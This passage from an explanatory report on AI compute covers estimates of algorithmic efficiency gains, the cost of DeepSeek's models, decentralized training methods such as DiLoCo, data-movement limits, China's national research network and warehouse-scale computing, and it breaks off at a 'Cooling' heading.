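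A second estimate, by a partly different team, starts from test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives k, since those models share their methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score, a bit over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score fell about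 sixfold a year.

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

In the formula, a smaller k means that extra compute accounts for less of the improvement and methods account for more. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so the full range is 1 to 50. At the low end, methods hardly improve at all.

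The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses the simplest method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the team recorded the least compute anyone had used to reach it, and how quickly that record fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

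The yearly falls behind these figures range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the ability level. One critic thought that a few wasteful models, particularly Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections stand, namely that newer developers may train more specifically for the benchmarks and that some test questions leak into the training data. MIRI estimates a 20-fold fall overall for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but predicted a similar fall, 13-fold, for one of the highest levels.

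### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured how fast followers repeat what a leader has already done, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can skip many of the leader's experiments and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The follower's training compute then excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even though the follower needed that model. So 16-fold or 60-fold may be a fair guide to how quickly an ability spreads, but neither figure is a sound basis for predicting how soon the first AGI would fit on a small cluster.

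Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they produce long chains of text before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning improved models as much as using up to ten times the compute in the main training run would have. A small laboratory could train such a model for less than an older one of equal ability, but then have to spend much more to run it.

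Lower estimates often put the fall at about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from a study of prices. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the three figures don't measure the same thing. The price study is about the cost of running models, and Amodei was guessing from what he knew of his own industry.

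Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain called "algorithmic" might come from better training data. It estimates that the hardware needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If data is the main cause, a small laboratory needs access to good data more than clever designs. Some of that data is public, but companies also pay experts to write it or generate it with their own large models, which takes chips.

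### What a thousand chips could train

These rates can be turned into dates. Take a laboratory with 1,000 H100s, which is within reach of a well-funded start-up or a large university. In 100 days at 40% utilisation it can do:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute needed to match it must fall about 145-fold before this laboratory can do so. The time this takes is ln(145) divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, which gives these dates:

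| Yearly fall | Time needed | The laboratory could match Grok 4 by |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5 years | early 2030 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 years | spring 2028 |
| 16-fold | 1.8 years | spring 2027 |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | autumn 2026 |

Renting the chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $5 million, compared with about $490 million to train Grok 4.

All four dates assume that the laboratory's chips never improve and that the laboratory learns every new method as soon as somebody finds it.

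### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation assumes that an improvement in methods helps everybody equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. A modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain for small models stayed under 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate.

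They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. If that trend continued to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, switching to transformers would cut the compute needed 352-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues' better division of compute between model size and data would cut it a further 3.7-fold. With the gains that don't depend on scale, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than ordinary chips did.

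These large figures are extrapolated from experiments in which the biggest transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments stop at methods from 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive, which seems too strong, but it offers a useful extreme case. Suppose capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If A = 100, a laboratory with T = 10 reaches 10 × 10 = 100 and one with T = 100 reaches 100 × 100 = 10,000, so ten times the compute gives a hundred times the capability. If A then doubles, neither laboratory gains anything until it gets more chips.

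In a world like that, a small laboratory would never catch up by waiting for better ideas. But the two big improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified are within reach of the laboratory with 1,000 H100s, which can do 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 250 times the scale at which they calculated the 3,360-fold gain. By their standards it is a large laboratory, and the people who miss out on these gains are those with a few chips at most.

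Future improvements are a bigger worry for it, because some may only pay off at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. People with fewer chips might look for and find methods that work well at a smaller scale.

### DeepSeek

The best-known case of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It was about as good as the leading American models that didn't use long reasoning. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made to satisfy American export controls. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many newspapers compared this figure with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that American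 companies were spending.

The published hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, this computation averages about a third of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. The cluster had 2,048 chips, so the run took a little under two months.

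DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the rent for one training run. DeepSeek said this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, which would be about $60 million at $30,000 a chip. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research computing. If DeepSeek was similar, its research computing for V3 cost about $25 million to $55 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which would make it a fairly large owner of computing hardware itself.

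The same applies to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, but that training started from the finished V3. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, the real cost includes some of OpenAI's spending.

The remaining gain is still impressive, but it is consistent with the estimates above. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and came out 21 months before V3. DeepSeek built a better model with a sixth of that compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given ability fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly where the existing trend would have put it, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had got there first.

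By September 2025 DeepSeek had gone further with little extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the laboratory with 1,000 H100s could do in 110 days. It was the highest-scoring model in MIRI's main data set, which leaves out Grok 4 because its training compute is less certain. With Grok 4 included, the calculation shows the compute needed for some levels of ability falling more than a billionfold a year, which can only happen if models trained with far less compute matched Grok 4's scores within weeks or months. Something close to the 145-fold fall may therefore have happened almost immediately, as measured by benchmarks. Either Grok 4's training was very wasteful or the benchmarks miss much of what its extra compute achieved, and probably both are partly true.

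DeepSeek's approach saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may use different parameters, so the chips have to hold all 671 billion. At one byte per parameter, that takes 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in an eight-chip H100 server.

### How far open and small models trail the leaders

One can measure how long an ability takes to become available to people without a data centre. This avoids having to estimate training compute, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI has done this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight model had trailed the best model of any kind by about three months on average since 2023.

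The lag was longer for models small enough to run on one gaming card. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that an Nvidia RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Tim Tyler had expected server farms to be 5 to 10 years ahead of desktop computers.

The lag probably understates the leaders' advantage. Small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because their developers have few parameters to work with and concentrate on what the tests measure. These models store fewer facts and lose coherence sooner on long tasks. Laboratories also keep some of their best systems private for a while.

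It also doesn't show that anyone could have trained these models at home. The companies that release them own or rent large clusters, and they often use a much bigger model to produce the training data. The gaming card only has to run the finished model. This supports Steven Byrnes's view that a mature AI may need little hardware, but it gives much less support to the idea that a small group could build the first one.

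The leading laboratories' models are also close to one another in ability. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 of each other, even though their developers had quite different amounts of hardware. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so that gap is roughly four months of progress.

### When the largest owners use the same improvements

Supporters of large data centres can fairly reply that better methods, which let a small laboratory reach last year's ability, also let the largest laboratory get more out of its own chips. If the hardware needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the 1,000-chip laboratory matches Grok 4 after 2.8 years. By then the leader would have the better methods too and, at the past growth of 4.5-fold a year, about 65 times the compute of Grok 4.

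A laboratory that never adds chips therefore falls further behind each year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better methods alone would improve its models by about 0.3 a year, while the frontier rises by 0.55. The gap would grow by about 0.25 a year, which is five or six months of progress at the frontier.

The picture is different for a smaller laboratory that grows at the same pace as the leader. If the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold a year and everybody's methods improve threefold, the leader's effective compute (the compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows 13.5-fold. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips then reaches any given ability about 11 months later:

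ln(10) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 0.88 years

If methods improve sixfold, the delay is about 8 months. Without any progress in methods, it would be 18 months, based on hardware growth alone. So even if every improvement is equally useful to everyone, progress in methods shortens the time by which the leader is ahead. It does not change the ratio of the two laboratories' compute, so the larger one can still run ten times as many copies.

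The difference in ability also shrinks when measured by loss, but it stays the same on the benchmark scale. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, 145 times the compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by a little more than half. As methods improve, the avoidable loss shrinks for both laboratories, and so does the difference between them. On the benchmark scale, with a k of 0.168, a 145-fold advantage in compute is always worth about 0.84, or four fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The loss is the better-established measure, but the benchmark scale is probably the closer guide to what a model can do, which is what people care about.

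Secrecy could also help the leader. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) analyses how "meek" models, those with small budgets, catch up as hardware and methods improve for everyone. A large company may keep its best methods and data to itself, which would slow the catching up a lot, though small models would still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. If methods improve threefold a year inside the leading company but only a twofold improvement becomes public, the laboratory with 1,000 H100s would need over seven years to match Grok 4 instead of four and a half.

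So far, secrets haven't lasted that long. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and DeepSeek published a working method four months later. Testing that method took little compute. A method whose benefit appears only in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to copy, even for a competitor who knew exactly what it was.

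## Whether the capacity has to stand in one place

A laboratory with 1,000 chips would be much better off if it could join its machines with those of a hundred similar laboratories. Large companies also have a reason to combine sites, because supplying enough electricity to one place is hard. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* gives the example of five gigawatts, which would be difficult to find at a single American site but easier to gather across several counties or states. Whether either plan works depends on how much data the chips must exchange during training, and how often.

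### Dividing a training run

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and update the model. Engineers call the list of changes the gradient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training at about 235,000 steps, with 63 million tokens in each batch.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. Each group sends one number per parameter at every step. The amount sent doesn't depend on how much text the group has processed, so it helps to give each group plenty of text between exchanges.

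Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the network on different chips. The chips with the early layers pass their results to the chips with the later ones, and in the backward pass the corrections return the same way. For each token, one list of numbers crosses each boundary between chips in each direction. A list of 16,000 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 32 kilobytes. Engineers feed the batch through in small portions, because otherwise most of the chips would be idle at any moment.

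Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Every chip multiplies the same input by its own part of the layer's parameters, and the chips must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. In a common version, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 exchanges of a list of numbers for every token, whereas a similar list crosses a pipeline boundary only twice. The chips can do little else while they wait, so engineers usually use tensor parallelism only within a server or a rack.

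A large training run combines these methods. Tensor parallelism uses the links inside a rack, which are the fastest, while data parallelism is usually the easiest method to spread across buildings or cities.

### The bandwidth problem

Suppose that two distant sites each hold a copy of a model with 10¹² parameters and exchange gradients at 2 bytes per parameter, over a link of 100 gigabits per second:

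10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

If a step takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips then sit idle for 160 seconds, so they are busy only 6% of the time. A faster link would solve this, but to cut the idle time to half a second it would have to carry 32 terabits per second, 320 times as much.

Alternatively, the sites can exchange updates less often. If they do so every 500 steps, they work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so they spend about 3% of their time waiting. (This rises to about 6% if they send their updates to a central point and wait for the average to come back.) But between exchanges each copy of the network learns from different text, so the copies diverge, and averaging them could easily produce a bad network.

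### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the average can be surprisingly good. Their method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", repeats this cycle:

1. Every worker (a site with its own chips and its own share of the text) receives the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for a number of inner steps, typically 500, with the usual training method for language models. Worker i ends up with the parameters θᵢ.
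3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved, θ − θᵢ, and the workers average these differences. This is the only time they communicate.
4. An outer step treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and one worker moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94, the average decrease is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer step also uses the direction of changes in earlier rounds (a technique called Nesterov momentum), so it moves the parameter further when successive rounds change it in the same direction. Simple averaging performed poorly in the team's tests.

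For the main test, the team trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued for another 64,000, which for DiLoCo meant 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Compute and text | Time | Exchanges between workers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
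| Eight workers, exchange after every step | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than the eight workers that communicated 500 times as often. The comparison may favour DiLoCo, because the team tuned its outer step settings but left the ordinary training settings unchanged, even for the run with a batch eight times as large. The last row of the table shows that the same compute could produce a better model if time didn't matter.

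Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The method also worked when each worker had a different kind of text, and when workers dropped out or joined during the run.

The method works less well with many workers. Going from 8 to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model that Douillard and colleagues trained had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

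### Later versions and the loss of quality

Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo. From their tables Epoch AI works out that going from one worker to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a centralised run for the same result:

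1.5^(ln(10,000) ÷ ln(8)) ≈ 6

Nobody has trained a model with anywhere near 10,000 workers, so the figure of six is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a company linking ten large sites would lose much less than a project linking thousands of small machines.

Other researchers have reduced the waiting. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the workers exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while they do so. They also send each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 32. Another method saves bandwidth by sending only the most important changes and adding the rest to a later message.

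*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies be identical after each round. The workers mix their parameters only partly, enough to keep the differences between copies small, and do part of the exchange while they train. The chips spent much more of their time on useful work, and the method withstood failed connections better. The models learned about as well as with DiLoCo, in some tests almost exactly as well. Another recent variant, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also aims for resilience.

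Most of this evidence is about loss or perplexity. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that researchers have hardly explored how models trained this way perform on later tasks. Two models with the same loss may perform differently on those tasks, so infrequent exchanges could harm model performance more than these results suggest.

### Linked company campuses

Large companies can avoid much of this loss because they can afford links fast enough to exchange gradients after every step. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google used ordinary data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings. Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Its software includes tools for training across data centres because, the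 company explains, a single facility may not have enough power, cooling or space.

Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in linking distant data centres. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. TechInformed reported that the company had added 120,000 miles of fibre to its dedicated network within a year, and that it says the system can grow to hundreds of thousands of GPUs across its sites.

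It is less clear what the sites do together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's technical account, *Infinite scale* (2025), makes the more modest claim that the network lets the company assign varied work to the sites, such as the main training, reinforcement learning and generating artificial data. One site could generate data while the other trained a model on it, which would need far less communication than spreading a single training run over both.

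Epoch AI has examined in detail whether a single training run could be spread over many sites. Its example divides a 10-gigawatt cluster among 23 sites in the eastern United States where gas power plants have spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the sites, which would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in total. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

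The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size, which is the amount of text processed in each step. A larger batch means fewer steps and so fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, adding more text does little to improve the update. Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller experiments to a useful maximum of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange must take less than a quarter of a second.

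Distance is a small part of the problem, because a signal in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre and so crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle. The sites must exchange 144 terabytes each time (at 2 bytes per parameter), which requires links of 6 petabits per second. That is 60,000 times as fast as the link in the earlier example and 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. With such links, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds.

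These links would add less than 0.2% to the total cost. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. Linking several sites adds connections that can fail, makes the software more complicated, and requires permits from many local authorities. Future training methods might also need more communication than today's. Epoch AI expects companies to link sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

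Fast links between sites reduce the need for one giant building, but they do little to reduce the need for giant capacity. Only a company that can pay for millions of chips gains much from a 6-petabit network, and the largest owners could use it to grow past the limits of any one site.

### Erdil's limit on data movement

Even with unlimited electricity and fibre, a company may not be able to use all its chips well in a single training run. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) examines how training slows down as the number of chips grows.

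A larger run that takes the same time needs more chips, but the batch can't grow indefinitely, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. As with Linpack, smaller tables are less efficient because a chip does less arithmetic with each number it fetches. Halving the height and width of two square tables cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip spends a larger share of its time fetching and sending numbers.

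According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't be done efficiently within three months using 2024 technology, because moving data begins to take up most of the time. This limit is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will reach it around the end of 2027.

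The 10-gigawatt example exceeds this limit by a factor of 2.5. In it, Epoch AI assumes that engineers have solved the problem of coordinating the chips inside each site, which is a large part of what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt. Their limit would also apply to a single building, so it is not a reason for or against spreading the chips out. Chips with faster memory and links would raise the limit, as would any method that makes larger batches useful.

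If the limit holds, the largest owner would have less of an advantage in training, because extra chips would add less and less to a single run. Those chips would still be just as useful for experiments and for running copies of the finished model.

### Volunteers over the internet

Some companies want to train models without giant data centres, using machines that many people contribute over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as separate from linking company sites, although both use some of the same methods. The volunteers' connections are much slower than those between company sites, and nobody controls all the machines.

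A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging DeepSeek-V3's gradient once at that speed, with 32-bit numbers, would take about 8 days. Exchanging it after each of the 235,000 steps would make training take about 5,000 years.

The methods described above would greatly reduce the communication time. If the machines exchange updates every 500 steps, communication takes about 11 years. Using 4-bit numbers as well cuts that to 16 months, and sending only a quarter of the changes cuts it to four months. Much of this communication could happen while the machines are training. Each method reduces quality somewhat, and developers haven't yet tested them all together in a run of this size. Still, Epoch AI is probably right that bandwidth alone doesn't rule out very large runs over the internet.

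Memory is another obstacle, since no home computer can hold 671 billion parameters. Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, puts different layers on different machines and compresses the data they exchange by up to 100 times. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines. The method suits larger models better, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent per token but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. The company's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to training with volunteers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its models show that the method works at a modest size.

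The best-known models of this kind come from the company Prime Intellect. Its INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The company used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. The machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging updates, which took up 16% of the total time. At most 14 clusters of eight GPUs took part at once, so even this run relied on data-centre hardware rather than home computers. It used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and roughly one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with similar compute around the same time, so the loss of quality was probably modest.

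INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out. Most of the machines only generate answers, which a program scores, and a smaller group uses the scores to update the model. The machines that generate answers need to download the new parameters only from time to time, and can work with a version that is several steps old. They never exchange gradients. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as updating the model.

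Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run. This is only one company's choice, but it suggests that a developer who can get enough chips in one place will usually train there.

The sizes are easier to compare if every network runs for 100 days. The table uses Epoch AI's figures from 2025:

| Network | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Templar, the largest active network for training over the internet | 8 × 10²⁴ |
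| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| A gigawatt site that cost as much as Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| The imagined 10-gigawatt cluster | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Templar delivers as much useful computation as about 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which is twice as many chips as the 1,000-chip laboratory has. Pooling can therefore already give a group much more computing capacity than many start-ups own. The Atlanta site alone is about 300 times as large as Templar.

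The compute of the largest projects that train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest training runs of any kind. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that its growth can last that long. From the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

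Even that range may be too high. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate tasks, so their machines didn't need to exchange data constantly, and the table's figure uses the project's peak speed for the whole 100 days. Bitcoin mining machines can't train neural networks, but they show how much hardware people will supply if it pays them. A training network would need a comparable source of income.

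The world has enough hardware. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre held less than 2% of all AI computing power in December 2025. But the large companies also own most of the rest, and they have little reason to lend it to a rival.

### China's Future Network Test Facility

A country whose chips are spread over many small sites might gain more from linking them than one with a few giant campuses. In December 2025 China formally opened a national research network, the China Environment for Network Innovation, that may help link such sites. It connects 40 cities with over 55,000 kilometres of fibre, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). Zhang had already reported, in *China's 'high-speed rail for computers' will boost AI development*, that the network was complete and operational.

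Gizmodo (2025) reported that the network lets distant computing centres work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. The figure comes from *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Jin writes that computing power pooled across 2,000 kilometres "can reach" 98% of the efficiency of one data centre with the same computing power. The article doesn't give the number of chips, the training method or the results of the single-site run. It also doesn't define efficiency, so the 98% might refer to training speed or chip use, neither of which measures the quality of the model.

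Jin does give training figures from the project's director, Liu Yunjie. A model with around 100 billion parameters needs over 500,000 rounds of training, and each takes about 16 seconds on the network, for a total of about three months. When the operators switched off the guaranteed bandwidth and added competing traffic, each round took over 20 seconds longer, which would add almost four months.

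As a rough check, the gradient of such a model at 2 bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. To wait for a full exchange after every round and lose only 2% of their time, the sites would need about 5 terabits per second, or 50 channels of 100 gigabits. A few channels could be enough if the exchanges were less frequent or overlapped with the training. The distance adds only about 10 milliseconds each way. So 98% efficiency is quite possible, but the published figures don't show how, or on what scale, the facility achieved it.

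The demonstration at the opening was a simpler test, in which engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, compared with a claimed 699 days over the ordinary internet. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* puts the speed at about 100 gigabits per second and notes that the claims rest on controlled demonstrations. The 699-day figure implies an ordinary connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many homes have.

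A more useful part of the demonstration compared two channels of 50 gigabits per second, one ordinary and one with guaranteed bandwidth. Competing traffic reduced the ordinary channel to less than 1 gigabit per second but did not affect the other. This matters a lot for training because one slow connection can keep every site waiting.

In an independent test on a different line of similar length, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*, used standard Nvidia network cards on a 100-gigabit connection running 2,100 kilometres from Shenzhen to Zhongwei. When one computer read data from the other, the speed varied between 0.2 and 98 gigabits per second; when it wrote data, the speed varied less, between 37 and 98 gigabits per second. The team suspected that the cards' method of controlling traffic suits the short distances inside a data centre, but couldn't confirm this because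 the cards' workings are secret. They wrote that training large models across such distances is still disputed and that the network is the bottleneck.

Their results show that a fast line isn't enough by itself, and that a claim of nearly perfect efficiency needs detailed measurements to support it. They don't disprove the 98% figure, since the new facility may use better equipment.

Jin presents the facility as a way to deal with advanced computing power that is scarce, varied and scattered. Better links help with the scattering, and Chinese researchers are working on the variety. For example, *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, proposes a system for training across clusters with different hardware. Neither approach reduces the scarcity, because sites joined at 98% efficiency are still limited by the chips they contain.

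## How large internet companies build and run capacity efficiently

Two owners of the same chips can get different amounts of work out of them. A careless owner wastes electricity on cooling, leaves machines idle and takes hours to restart after a fault. The largest internet companies have run enormous numbers of computers for over twenty years, so they ought to be good at avoiding such losses. If they are, a rival with the same budget would get less computing done.

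### A warehouse run as one computer

An index of the web doesn't fit on one machine, so a search company divides it among thousands of servers and sends each query to many of them at once. Online shops and social networks also have more data and visitors than one computer could handle, and they earn very little from each page they show. These companies therefore bought cheap servers in bulk and wrote software to cope with their faults.

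Server crashes are routine in systems this large. Google's servers, once past their early problems, each crash between 1.2 and 2 times a year, so in a service that runs on 2,000 of them, one crashes every two to four hours. When this happens, search software sends the query to another machine with the same data or returns results that lack a small part of the index. Users rarely notice, and technicians can replace the broken server later.

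Barroso and his Google colleague Urs Hölzle concluded in *The Datacenter as a Computer* (2009) that engineers should treat the whole building as one computer. Much of the hardware and software has to work together to give good service, so engineers have to design them together. For example, Google could use ordinary desktop disks because its software protected the data when one failed.

Reed and colleagues describe how the cloud companies developed their data centres. The companies began with standard servers in rented rooms. As they grew, they designed their own buildings and chose sites for cheap energy, tax breaks, and geological and political stability. They also studied how their processors, memory and disks failed, and used the results to tell manufacturers what to build. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing to anyone with a credit card.

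Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing*, describe a supercomputer as an instrument for running simulations at the highest speed, with less regard to cost. A warehouse-scale computer, by contrast, is supposed to deliver an agreed level of service as cheaply as possible. The two had already begun to use similar servers by 2017, and Ungerer and colleagues expected cloud computing to take over much of the scientific work that splits easily into independent parts.

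AI training runs in the internet companies' buildings, but it is one huge job whose parts all depend on each other, so it is more like a simulation than web search. These companies could therefore apply some of what they had learned to AI immediately, but they had to relearn some of it.

### Cooling

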